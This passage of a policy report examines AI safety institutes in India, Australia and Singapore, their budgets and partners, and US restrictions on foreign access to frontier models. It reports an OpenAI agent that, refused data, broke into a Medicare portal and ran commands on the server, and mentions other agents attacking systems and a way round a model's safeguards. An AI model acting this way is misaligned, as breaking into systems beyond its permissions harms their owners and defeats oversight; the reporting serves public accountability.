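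The sharpest criticism came from Rudra Chaudhuri, who works on technology policy at an initiative linked to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. In *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (Hindustan Times, 1 October 2026), he wrote that no Indian body "is dedicated solely to testing models being released to Indian users". He meant both foreign frontier models and those that Indian organisations build. He also wanted independent testing for the armed forces, so they would not have to trust the company selling them a system.

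Chaudhuri and the officials mostly agree about the facts but disagree about what it means for the institute to exist. He acknowledged that the ministry had announced an institute, received proposals and advertised for a director. Officials mean that it has a mandate and a place in a funded programme. Chaudhuri uses the word to mean that somebody could give the institute a model and receive an independent assessment, and officials have offered no evidence that anyone can.

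The 13 projects don't prove the officials right, because the mission could have funded all of them without creating an institute. It selected the first eight before Vaishnaw announced the institute, and it had already issued, in December 2024, the call that led to the other five.

Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained at the same event as Shrivastava that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". He is something of an insider, because his university is involved in two of the 13 projects. The farming project may eventually produce such a benchmark, but Chaudhuri pointed out that a benchmark's usefulness depends on the institution that can run tests with it.

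### What the British and American changes can explain

The 2025 shift cannot explain the institute's design or its emphasis on Indian conditions. The ministry had held its consultation and chosen the first eight projects by December 2024, and IndiaAI described the hub-and-spoke model two weeks before Peter Kyle spoke in Munich.

There is also little sign that India changed course afterwards. The call for partners appeared three months after the British renaming, so it could have reflected British influence. But it doesn't mention crime or national security, the new British priorities, and it keeps the focus on Indian tools and the needs of developing countries. Its line about next-generation systems slightly widened the institute's remit, and the director's advertisement in May 2026 widened it further by including model evaluation and red-teaming. The government has kept "Safety" in the institute's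 name.

Domestic problems better explain the delay. The mission lost its chief executive, Abhishek Singh, and left the post vacant for a time. In June 2026 the government gave the job to Saurabh Vijay, who already headed the authority for India's national identity system, according to Hindustan Times' *India AI Mission gets new CEO*. A part-time chief executive, a tiny budget and partners who must pay half their own costs would slow a new institute whatever Britain and the United States did.

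The US shift may have reduced the help available to India while it was preparing its institute. In 2024, a new Indian team could have hoped to learn from a US institute that was eager to work with foreign partners. By July 2025, the US had dropped out of the network's joint testing. This has had little effect on India so far, since it had no team to take part. The loss would matter more once the institute had staff, who would need training and partners to check their results.

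India also has its own reasons for its general preference for talking about development over danger. Nachiappan argues in *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit* that the government wanted to move the international debate away from "a narrow 'AI safety' lens". He sees its campaign for wider access to AI partly as protection against rules written by richer countries. American officials also disliked talk of safety and global rules, but they were defending the companies that already led the field.

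### Partners after the New Delhi summit

India has not announced a cooperation agreement between its institute and either UK AISI or CAISI, and it is not a member of the network. It had more success hosting the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where the declaration won 89 signatories, according to The Asia Group (2026), an American consultancy. They included China, the European Union and the United States, which had refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier. The declaration's voluntary approach made it easier for such different governments to agree.

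The most relevant result for a safety institute is the Trusted AI Commons, through which countries will share technical tools, benchmarks and advice on making AI secure and reliable. India could get tests it cannot afford to develop and share its own work on Indian languages in return. India would still need people to run the tests. A shared collection also doesn't provide access to unreleased models, and governments are unlikely to put their most sensitive methods in it.

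Companies made separate promises at the summit. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere signed the New Delhi Frontier Commitments with four Indian developers: Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. They agreed to publish anonymised information about how people use AI before the next summit, and to improve the testing of models in different languages, cultures and practical uses.

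In New Delhi, the companies promised better data and better tests for ordinary users. Despite their name, these commitments do not cover the gravest risks from frontier AI, which the companies' 2024 promises at Seoul had addressed. The new commitments match India's priorities and could help people whose languages developers have neglected, but they give the Indian institute no role in judging whether a model is too dangerous to release.

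The companies do not need the institute to do this work either. Anthropic announced evaluations for Indian conditions with three local organisations. One of them, Karya, is also working on the government's project on gender bias in farming advice. Such partnerships can produce good tests, but the developer helps decide what to measure, and Chaudhuri wanted an independent assessment.

India's closest new ties with the United States concern industry. On 20 February it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of minerals, semiconductors and AI infrastructure and to depend less on China. Chaudhuri counts its working groups among the places where governments are now writing AI standards, so membership may give India some influence over those standards. But The Asia Group's account of Pax Silica mentions no joint testing of models.

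The two governments also agreed on a US-India AI Opportunity Partnership, in which both promised regulation that favours growth over restriction. That promise suits CAISI, which has been told to resist burdensome rules abroad, better than it suits an institute whose findings might lead to such rules. India can still regulate, but a recommendation to restrict an American model would now be more awkward for its ministers.

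Other partnerships do not depend on the United States or Britain. At the summit, 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere started the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI to carry out safety research suited to developing countries. *The door is open*, a September 2026 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, proposed using BRICS, the group of emerging powers that includes India and China, to train people in AI evaluation. These partners know more than Britain or the United States about the problems India has chosen to study, but they are less able to help with access to the newest American models.

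### Why the cyber work went to CERT-In

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency that deals with cyber-attacks, took up part of the work that an AI safety institute might have done, largely for practical reasons. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for use in cyber defence. CERT-In, the cybercrime centre, the agency that protects critical infrastructure, and a unit of the telecoms department later received access, which American restrictions then ended. All four had systems to defend and staff to defend them, whereas the safety institute was still looking for a director.

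For the government, the threat was also a problem for services that millions of Indians use. The Reserve Bank of India identified AI as a new kind of operational risk, according to Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026). In that column, Lalitagauri Kulkarni warned that frontier models help attackers find and exploit flaws faster and at lower cost, and argued that India should be able to judge when a model is safe enough for its own conditions. A bank or telecoms company with a newly discovered flaw needs a warning and a repair, which is CERT-In's normal work.

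By 13 July 2026 CERT-In had opened an AI "war room". According to S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior official, its staff use models with 60–70% of the capability of frontier models such as Mythos to look for vulnerabilities and possible repairs (Aryan, 2026, *Cert-In operationalises AI war room to work on frontier AI models*). They work in sandboxes, closed computer environments where a mistake should not damage anything outside. Krishnan called this a "dry run" for when India has full access to the strongest models. He also wanted the government to process sensitive material on its own premises and to develop protection that does not rely heavily on foreign models.

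The dry run is a sensible use of the models India can get, but it may miss the worst attacks. Krishnan did not explain how CERT-In calculated the 60–70% figure. In the British and American test, Kimi K3 got about 60% as far through a simulated attack as the best American models and rarely finished it. A defender who practised against a model like that would rarely see the final stages of an attack.

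CERT-In's work leaves the institute with the subjects it already emphasises, such as languages, bias and deepfakes. A large gap remains in testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. CERT-In has no evident role in such testing, and no Indian body has published a test of this kind. In April 2026 the government was setting up an expert committee to assess emerging capabilities and risks, according to Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight*. Its members come from universities and industry associations, and its job is to advise a group of ministers and senior officials. It could tell them that a danger deserves study, but somebody else would have to run the experiments.

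Loss of control is harder to separate from CERT-In's work, as the British institute's cyber tests had shown. If an agent in the war room attacked a system that nobody had told it to touch, CERT-In could repair the flaw that let it in. But the institute has yet to hire the kind of researchers who could find out why the agent did so and whether it would do so again. In October, Shrivastava cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face when he called for proper regulation and guardrails, so at least one official responsible for the institute regards such behaviour as India's concern.

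## What changed for Australia's institute?

Australia announced an AI safety institute on 25 November 2025, nine months after Britain renamed its own and almost six months after the United States created CAISI. Because Australia had no institute when those changes were made, they could affect only whether it founded one, what ministers asked the institute to do and which partners it found once it opened.

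### Eighteen months after Seoul

Australia had signed the Seoul statement in May 2024, and its researchers took part in two of the network's joint exercises although the country had no institute. The idea of creating one had many supporters, including the Business Council of Australia and the country's academy of technological sciences, according to Information Age, the news site of the Australian Computer Society. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, had said that Australia "desperately" needed an institute.

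The most likely reason for the wait is that ministers were still deciding whether to regulate AI. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, had proposed ten mandatory guardrails, or legal requirements for high-risk uses of AI. After the election, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave Husic's job to Tim Ayres, and the government lost interest in the idea. A week after announcing the institute, the government released a National AI Plan that put all ten guardrails on hold (Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*). Husic kept arguing publicly for an AI act. The opposition's industry spokesman, Alex Hawke, said that the institute did not make up for the government's "dithering". He had a political interest in saying so, but 18 months is a long time to take to act on a commitment.

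An institute suited the new policy better than it had suited the old one. It could advise the existing regulators without any new law, and ministers could point to it when critics said they were ignoring AI's dangers. In a speech in May 2026, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said the government had not created a single AI regulator because AI would be in "every single part of our economy" (MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026)). The British renaming does little to explain Australia's delay, which had already lasted nine months by then.

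By the time of the announcement, neither the UK nor the US institute had "safety" in its name, and the network dropped the word within weeks. Australia kept it, apparently because its ministers expected an emphasis on safety to persuade a wary public to use AI. One part of the National AI Plan is called *Keep Australians safe*, and Ayres said the institute would make Australians "confident to use this game-changing technology safely". Howard Lutnick, by contrast, had associated safety with rules that held innovators back.

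The name also linked the institute to agreements Australia had signed. *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute* (Lundie, 2025) connected the plan to the Seoul commitments and to membership of the network. An article in The Strategist, *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, called instead for an "AI security and safety institute". Australia kept the older word, "safety", and Britain still signed an agreement with the new institute six months later.

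### A small office in the industry department

Ayres and Charlton promised that the institute would be operational in early 2026, according to MLex's *New AI safety institute to respond to risks, harms, Australian government says* (2025). Later accounts leave it unclear whether they kept that promise. On 25 May 2026, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) still described the institute as "currently being established". By 10 July, Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), on the independent MP's website, said it had become fully operational earlier in the year.

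Both can be right if the institute finished setting up in the six weeks between them. A few staff may well have started in early 2026, but they seem to have had no permanent head for some of that time. In late July Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, still called the general manager's appointment "recent". Mid-2026 is therefore a safer date to give for the opening than the one ministers promised.

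The institute's general manager is Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist. The institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, whose ministers also want businesses to use more AI. This is useful because the institute can pass its findings to the National AI Centre, which turns them into guidance for companies. The arrangement could become awkward if the institute found a serious fault in a product that the ministers were encouraging businesses to adopt.

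Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, gives the Australian institute's budget as A$29.4 million over four years, or about A$7.4 million a year, roughly half of what CAISI receives. Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, puts the budget of Singapore's institute at about A$11 million a year and Canada's at about A$50 million over five years. Britain allocated its institute around A$460 million in its 2025 spending review. Weatherall reports that a much larger Australian budget had strong support at that month's AI Safety Forum, which the institute sponsors.

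The institute has its own technical specialists, but the department does not say how many. If each cost A$250,000 a year in salary and overheads, the whole budget would pay for about 30 people and leave nothing for computing power. Australia can use Britain's free testing software and learn from its published results, so it doesn't need to match British spending. It is unclear whether such a small team can do what the government has asked of it.

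### Two jobs for one team

The institute's *About us* page lists three goals: analyse and test new AI models and applications, help regulators and agencies respond to risks and harms, and shape how AI is developed and governed "in Australia's interests". The first and second goals place competing demands on the staff.

Under the first, the institute concentrates on frontier models, including agents that pursue goals on their own. It aims to study how advanced systems behave when many interact, and to improve methods for measuring new risks. The department's description does not mention biological or chemical weapons or use the term "loss of control", and it refers to cyber threats only as a subject of the network's past exercises. The remit is broad enough to cover all of these, but it doesn't require the institute to study any of them.

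The institute's first known projects do relate to loss of control. It is working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, on the risks that arise when AI agents interact. For example, one company's purchasing agent and another's sales agent might each behave well when tested alone, but together they could settle on a deal that neither company wanted. A second project, with CSIRO, is about alignment, or making AI systems behave as intended.

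Under its second goal, the institute monitors what AI does to families, communities and businesses, and supports the agencies that enforce laws on privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workers' rights and discrimination. Weatherall's examples of present harms include apps that produce fake nude images, scams that use cloned voices, and chatbots that have isolated teenagers. Australia expects its institute to help the agencies that deal with discrimination, whereas Britain told its institute not to focus on bias.

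Conroy has said she intends to cover both present harms and frontier risks, with attention to harms to the most vulnerable people. That will be hard with perhaps a few dozen staff. Suppose a regulator needs technical evidence about a fake-nudes app in the same week that a developer releases a model unusually good at hacking. The regulator's request is likely to come first, because it has a deadline and the app has identifiable victims, while the institute could postpone the hacking tests without anyone complaining.

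When the government announced the institute, Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland told Information Age that other parts of government already dealt with current risks and with adoption. He wanted a leader who would focus on frontier AI and have "credibility in Silicon Valley", since the institute would have to negotiate with companies for access. His colleague Alexander Saeri asked for a mission statement centred on frontier risk and enough money for the computing power to investigate it. The government gave the institute a broader mission than either wanted.

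That choice has a reasonable defence. Australia's regulators need technical help now, and a government that ignored people already suffering from AI-enabled abuse would struggle to justify spending on dangers that have not yet appeared. Weatherall, too, criticises the budget but not the breadth of the remit. Her position is the most consistent of the three, because the institute would need more money to justify a remit this broad.

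Australia has kept "safety" in its institute's name, but the institute's partners resemble those of the British institute. They include the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which handles signals intelligence and cyber security as GCHQ does in Britain, and the wider intelligence community, so the institute's staff have close links to the security services.

### The memorandum with Britain

Charlton and Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, signed a memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026. Under it, the two institutes aim to share information on new AI capabilities and risks, and on the best ways to test AI systems. They also plan joint research on measuring, testing and managing risks, and promise to support the network.

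The two governments presented the agreement differently. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology called it a pact on "AI security risks". Its press release says the institutes will track how frontier systems could be used in cyber-attacks and to strengthen defences, and cites UK AISI research on how quickly models' hacking skills are improving. Narayan also singled out cyber security.

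On the Australian side, Ayres and Charlton's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security* describes cooperation on "safe and trustworthy AI" and does not mention cyber-attacks. It lists support for the network as one of the agreement's three aims, whereas the British release mentions the network only as one way UK AISI works with other countries.

These differences probably reflect what each government wanted its own public to hear. Information on "emerging AI capabilities and risks" can easily include hacking, so the Australian wording doesn't exclude anything in the British version. A more important difference is that the British release says the agreement will "open the door" to staff exchanges, while neither Australian account mentions them. The exchanges sound more like a possibility than a plan, which is a pity, because a new institute needs training more than almost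 anything else. An Australian tester who spent six months in London could learn from experienced colleagues how to design a cyber test and recognise a misleading result, skills that are difficult to learn from published guidance.

The memorandum offers Australia test methods, shared information, joint research and some political backing for work on frontier risk. In describing the memorandum, neither government promises Australia access to unreleased models or to what Britain finds in them. Access to such models became a more pressing concern the following month, when Washington restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models. The phrase about emerging capabilities could cover Britain's findings, but the developers would still have a say in what Britain shared.

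Australia seems never to have had a comparable arrangement with the American institute. The department's page lists the network, the joint exercises and memoranda with developers, but nothing with CAISI or its predecessor. In 2024, when the American institute was eager to work with foreign partners, Australia had no institute to sign an agreement, and the two countries cooperated through the network. Singapore lost joint projects it had already planned with the Americans, whereas Australia lost only the chance to make such an arrangement, which it might have done if it had acted on the Seoul statement sooner.

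### An agent in the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website connected to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small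 test file.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted anything or kept a way to regain access. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported in September that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had called the impact "relatively minor". He also said the contacts with other government websites appeared to have been "entirely normal", which is hard to reconcile with the later account of the first, failed attempt.

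The agent's behaviour was more worrying than the damage. Its task was harmless, but when the portal denied it access to some of the information, it broke in to get the rest. Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The Australian agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list had behaved similarly, on a smaller scale.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, but the company waited until 10 September to report it to the government. It emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told ASD and took the portal offline.

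The AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email and three months after the break-in. That afternoon an aide to the minister for government services asked the agency's head of cyber security whether he had involved the institute. He had not, because his team had focused on checking the report, fixing the flaw and looking for other damage. The aide suggested sending the institute some advice on the Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Conroy contacted him soon afterwards.

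Officials dealing with a rogue AI agent thought of the AI Safety Institute late, and partly because they worried how the delay would look. Services Australia was right to close the security hole first, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) was better placed than the institute to help. But someone also had to ask why the agent ignored the refusals and whether it would do so again, which is what the institute exists to study.

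The breach also exposed a weakness in pre-deployment testing. An institute that examines only the version of a model planned for release can miss what the company's internal agents do beforehand. To learn about such behaviour, a government needs prompt reports from the company or inspectors inside it, and in June 2026 Australia could require neither. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, complained of "no federal oversight of AI models". She wanted companies to test the methods agents use as well as the results they achieve.

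### The plan for a regulator

The government had begun to move towards regulation before it knew of the breach. In July 2026 Albanese promised to legislate national AI standards the following year and to set up an Office of AI in his own department, which the broadcaster SBS described as a shift away from light-touch regulation. Later that month ministers published a list of safety priorities that covered online harm, privacy, workplaces, consumer protection and automated decisions by federal agencies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). In August parliament appointed a joint committee to study AI's risks and opportunities. But in July Charlton still said that safety was a job for "every relevant agency and regulator", and most of the ministers' priorities concerned everyday harms.

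After the breach, politicians paid far more attention to the companies that build frontier models. On 12 October the committee wrote to Albanese, recommending that leading AI companies have independent experts on the inside to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted Australian security agencies to get early access to new models trained in Australia (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

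Albanese's department led a separate rapid review across government agencies, and the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One was to consider deadlines for companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Another was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model does harm that its company took no reasonable steps to stop. Existing law may not cover such a case. In September, government sources told the broadcaster ABC that OpenAI had probably not broken Australian law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. The police received no formal report of a crime and opened no investigation.

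On 10 November 2026 Albanese and three of his ministers announced a new regulator for frontier AI companies, with the power to enforce "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out six proposed duties. A company that wanted to operate in Australia would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout a model's development and deployment;
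- identify and manage serious risks from its models;
- allow independent evaluation of them;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- publish the framework it uses to manage safety and security; and
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

In the Medicare breach, a duty to notify quickly would have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's internal record of the incident and its email. It would not have helped in the previous eight weeks, when the company had apparently not noticed what its agent had done. Only better controls during development could have helped then, and a regulator in Canberra would find those difficult to inspect.

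Officials said in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments and the regulator would punish companies that refused them. At present the institute, like the larger UK AISI and CAISI, can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. With the regulator's support, it could require developers to allow testing, which the other two cannot do.

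It would also need many more qualified people. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the testers and investigators, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society's members would benefit from the hiring, but the question was fair given the institute's budget of about A$7.4 million a year. The parliamentary committee's final report, which made 46 recommendations, also called for more funding for the institute.

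None of this was law in early December 2026. In September Charlton expected the government to introduce a bill by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027. By November the government was promising only further details by the end of the year and a bill in 2027. It had not published a draft, a start date or the thresholds for which companies and models the law would cover.

The committee also proposed giving evaluators "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, and suggested that developers training models offshore could meet the same requirements through the network of safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). That would make Australian law depend partly on British or American evaluators. CAISI is unlikely to take on this role, because Lutnick told it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. UK AISI is a more plausible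 choice, and the memorandum of May 2026 gives the British and Australian institutes a basis for discussing it. But UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill, and they might be less open with its staff if its findings could lead to penalties in Australia.

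## Can these institutes still reach the most advanced models?

The institutes of Singapore, India and Australia currently depend on permission to test the most advanced models, although Australia's planned regulator may eventually be able to make developers open their models to government testers. The institutes can wait for a model's public release, join a developer's restricted programme, sign a memorandum with the developer, or rely on what a larger institute shares with them. Each route allows a different kind of test, and in June 2026 the American government showed that it could quickly close some of these routes.

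### Four routes to a model

The simplest way for an institute to reach a model is to use the public release. Anyone with an account can test how a model handles Singlish, how easily users can get round its safeguards, or how it behaves inside a company's booking system, but they get the same version as every other customer. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI*, it has the same underlying "brain" as the unreleased Mythos, but its safeguards divert potentially dangerous questions to weaker models. An Australian researcher who asks Fable to break into a simulated power station therefore learns a lot about the safeguards but little about what Mythos could do.

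A restricted programme gives selected organisations a model that the public can't use. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 by offering Claude Mythos Preview to the American and British governments and about 50 companies and other organisations, most of them American. The model was unusually good at finding unknown software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to find them before attackers did. On 2 June it said it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reported that Australian security agencies would be among the new organisations. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak.

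Glasswing suits a cyber agency better than a safety institute. Members use the model to search their own software for flaws, which they then repair. An Anthropic spokesperson said access was "tightly scoped" to organisations that defend critical infrastructure or run systems in core sectors, according to iTnews' *Anthropic opens Claude Mythos Preview AI program to Australia*. A safety institute also needs to study the model itself, which the programme's stated purpose does not cover. For example, it needs to find out whether the model would attack an outside system to finish a task or help a novice make a pathogen.

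A memorandum with a developer can let an institute test the developer's models, even before release, as the American institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did. It can also commit the developer to little more than regular meetings.

A small institute that receives only a larger institute's results can use them to advise its government, but it can't repeat the tests or add its own questions, such as whether the safeguards work in Telugu. Australia's memorandum with Britain, as the Australian Government (2026) describes it, offers this kind of help but not access to models.

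### The directive of 12 June

Ten days after Anthropic expanded Glasswing, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived by letter on 12 June. The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern.

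The department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the directive as an export control. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that American export rules have long covered software and technical data as well as physical goods. Officials designed them for separate transfers, such as sending a file to a buyer abroad. An online model answers requests from anywhere at any time, so it isn't obvious whether the "export" is the model's weights, each answer, or the ability behind it. The government had not settled that question through public rulemaking before issuing the directive.

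Anthropic could not reliably screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its staff were a further obstacle because, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* points out, some of the people who built and maintained these models were foreign nationals.

Why the government acted is still disputed. Anthropic traced the order to a way around Fable's safeguards that Amazon researchers had discovered. Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

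Other proposed explanations are Anthropic's decision to share a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company, its earlier dispute with the Pentagon, and a fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer notes that the last explanation rests on a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it. The Amazon explanation has the best support, but the government has not published its letter.

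The reason matters to foreign institutes because it affects which models Washington might restrict next. Hoefer distinguishes two approaches. Under the first, the government restricts a model only if it gives an adversary something that other available models don't. Under the second, a sensitive ability is enough, even if rival models have it too. Anthropic's defence relied on the first approach. Hoefer finds serious arguments for both. One for the second is that a government that waits for proof may act too late to stop a dangerous ability from spreading. The second approach could cover nearly every frontier model, but even the first would cover models with new abilities, which an institute studying frontier risk most needs to see.

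The ban lasted about 18 days. After working with the government and Amazon, Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos, although in one case the model had written code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic still tightened Fable's safeguards, accepting that they would flag harmless requests slightly more often. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then withdrew the controls in a letter seen by the BBC. According to Information Age, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, and reserved the department's right to reimpose a licence requirement.

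Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only to a limited group. Information Age understood the group to be a set of American organisations, while *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) described it as the original members of Glasswing. These descriptions largely overlap, and neither includes the foreign agencies that had joined in June.

### What happened in India, Australia and Singapore

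The Indian government had only just gained access. In early June, unnamed sources said Glasswing had fewer than ten Indian members, including government agencies and private firms, according to Metro Vaartha's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic's Mythos*. Aryan later named four of the agencies, including CERT-In, and reported that the American restrictions had ended their access.

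The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* differs, reporting that CERT-In was still "in contention" in June. The agencies may have received approval but not had time to use the model. In either version, CERT-In had no access to Mythos in mid-July, when the ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, said talks with the Americans were continuing.

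In late June Washington had assured India that it would keep its access to American AI, according to the OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026). Within days India had access to Fable, but not to Mythos. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should not settle for "discretionary access" and should seek the same treatment as American allies, or at least published rules for trusted partners. Some Indian companies were considering Chinese open models, which they could run on their own computers. Gupta's sources expected companies that switched to be slow to return, because they would have to repeat their testing and certification.

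Australia lost access just as abruptly. The Australian Signals Directorate welcomed its inclusion in Glasswing at the start of June. It lost access two weeks later, according to Information Age's *Australia loses access to Anthropic’s most advanced AI*. Australian agencies still had no access to Mythos in early July, and neither they nor Anthropic seem to have announced its return since.

It is not entirely clear why Glasswing's foreign members lost access. They had joined to use Mythos Preview, but the directive named Mythos 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. Anthropic may already have moved its partners to the newer Mythos 5, or it may have stopped serving Mythos Preview abroad as a precaution.

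Researchers outside the security agencies lost Fable too. The Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests* complained in July that a decision "in another country's interests" had left Australia without frontier AI. It urged the government to spend more on research and computing power so that Australia could build specialised models. Such models might help with bushfires or the Great Barrier Reef, the academy's examples, but the AI Safety Institute could not use them to find out what Mythos can do.

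Singapore may have had less to lose. The Financial Times named 11 countries besides Australia that would join Glasswing in June, including India, Japan and South Korea, but not Singapore. Anthropic said there were more than 15 countries, so Singapore could have been one of those not named. Its institute would still have lost access to Fable, like everyone else.

Kenneth Tiong, an MP, asked how Singapore would secure its access to frontier models. MDDI (2026) replied that such models help with advanced research and cyber security but make up a small share of demand, and that export controls and geopolitics would continue to affect who could use them. The ministry said Singapore would work with several providers and make the most of the models that remained available. It did not answer Tiong's other question, about how large a lag behind the frontier Singapore could accept.

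MDDI's answer doesn't work for a safety institute, whose purpose is to examine the newest models for abilities that older ones lack. An institute without access to Mythos cannot learn about it by testing another model. The answer is sensible for a bank that wants a chatbot, because last year's model may be good enough.

Hendrix noticed an inconsistency in the American position. A week before the directive, the White House issued a memorandum insisting that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. The government then made a company disable Mythos for its allies, many of whom were already using it to look for flaws in critical systems. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the decision "baffling", since the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on the sale of advanced chips to China.

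### The pre-release framework

The directive was an emergency measure. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had already called for a more regular system of voluntary testing before release. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, the government may have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order lets developers and the government choose those partners together but sets no criteria.

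The framework applies to "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency decides which models qualify using a classified benchmark of hacking ability (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). A foreign institute therefore can't work out for itself whether a model is covered. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

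The administration began influencing model releases before it had finished the framework. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that federal officials had vetted. Three weeks later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the government was now deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases.

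Officials completed the framework by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House has never published it, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that it does not restrict open models once they are released. Foreign institutes can therefore keep downloading and testing open models, though these lag behind the best closed ones.

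The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, argues that the framework and the June directive together amount to licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. Under the order's wording, participation is voluntary, and no company is known to have been penalized for staying out. But every developer has seen the Commerce Department force a rival's main product offline in an evening, and would think hard before refusing a White House request, even though the order allows it.

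*The Many Open Questions*, an October article on the legal site Lawfare (Conner, 2026), asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Outsiders can't be certain because they haven't seen the text. The executive order suggests a delay rather than a ban, because it says the American government should have a model before other trusted partners, which implies that they will get it afterwards. A foreign institute could be one of these partners if American officials agreed.

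Even delayed access can defeat the purpose of pre-deployment testing. If the American review takes 30 days and the developer releases the model on day 31, a foreign tester has no time to find a weakness and get it fixed. To allow time for that, the developer would have to postpone the release, perhaps while its competitors did not.

### Britain loses its place and regains it

Britain's experience is the best evidence of how the system works in practice. UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, so it was still receiving some unreleased models in early June. Over the summer Anthropic produced a newer version, Mythos 5.1, but did not give it to UK AISI. The company said only "a set of U.S. organizations" had it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the missing access to a wider change in American policy.

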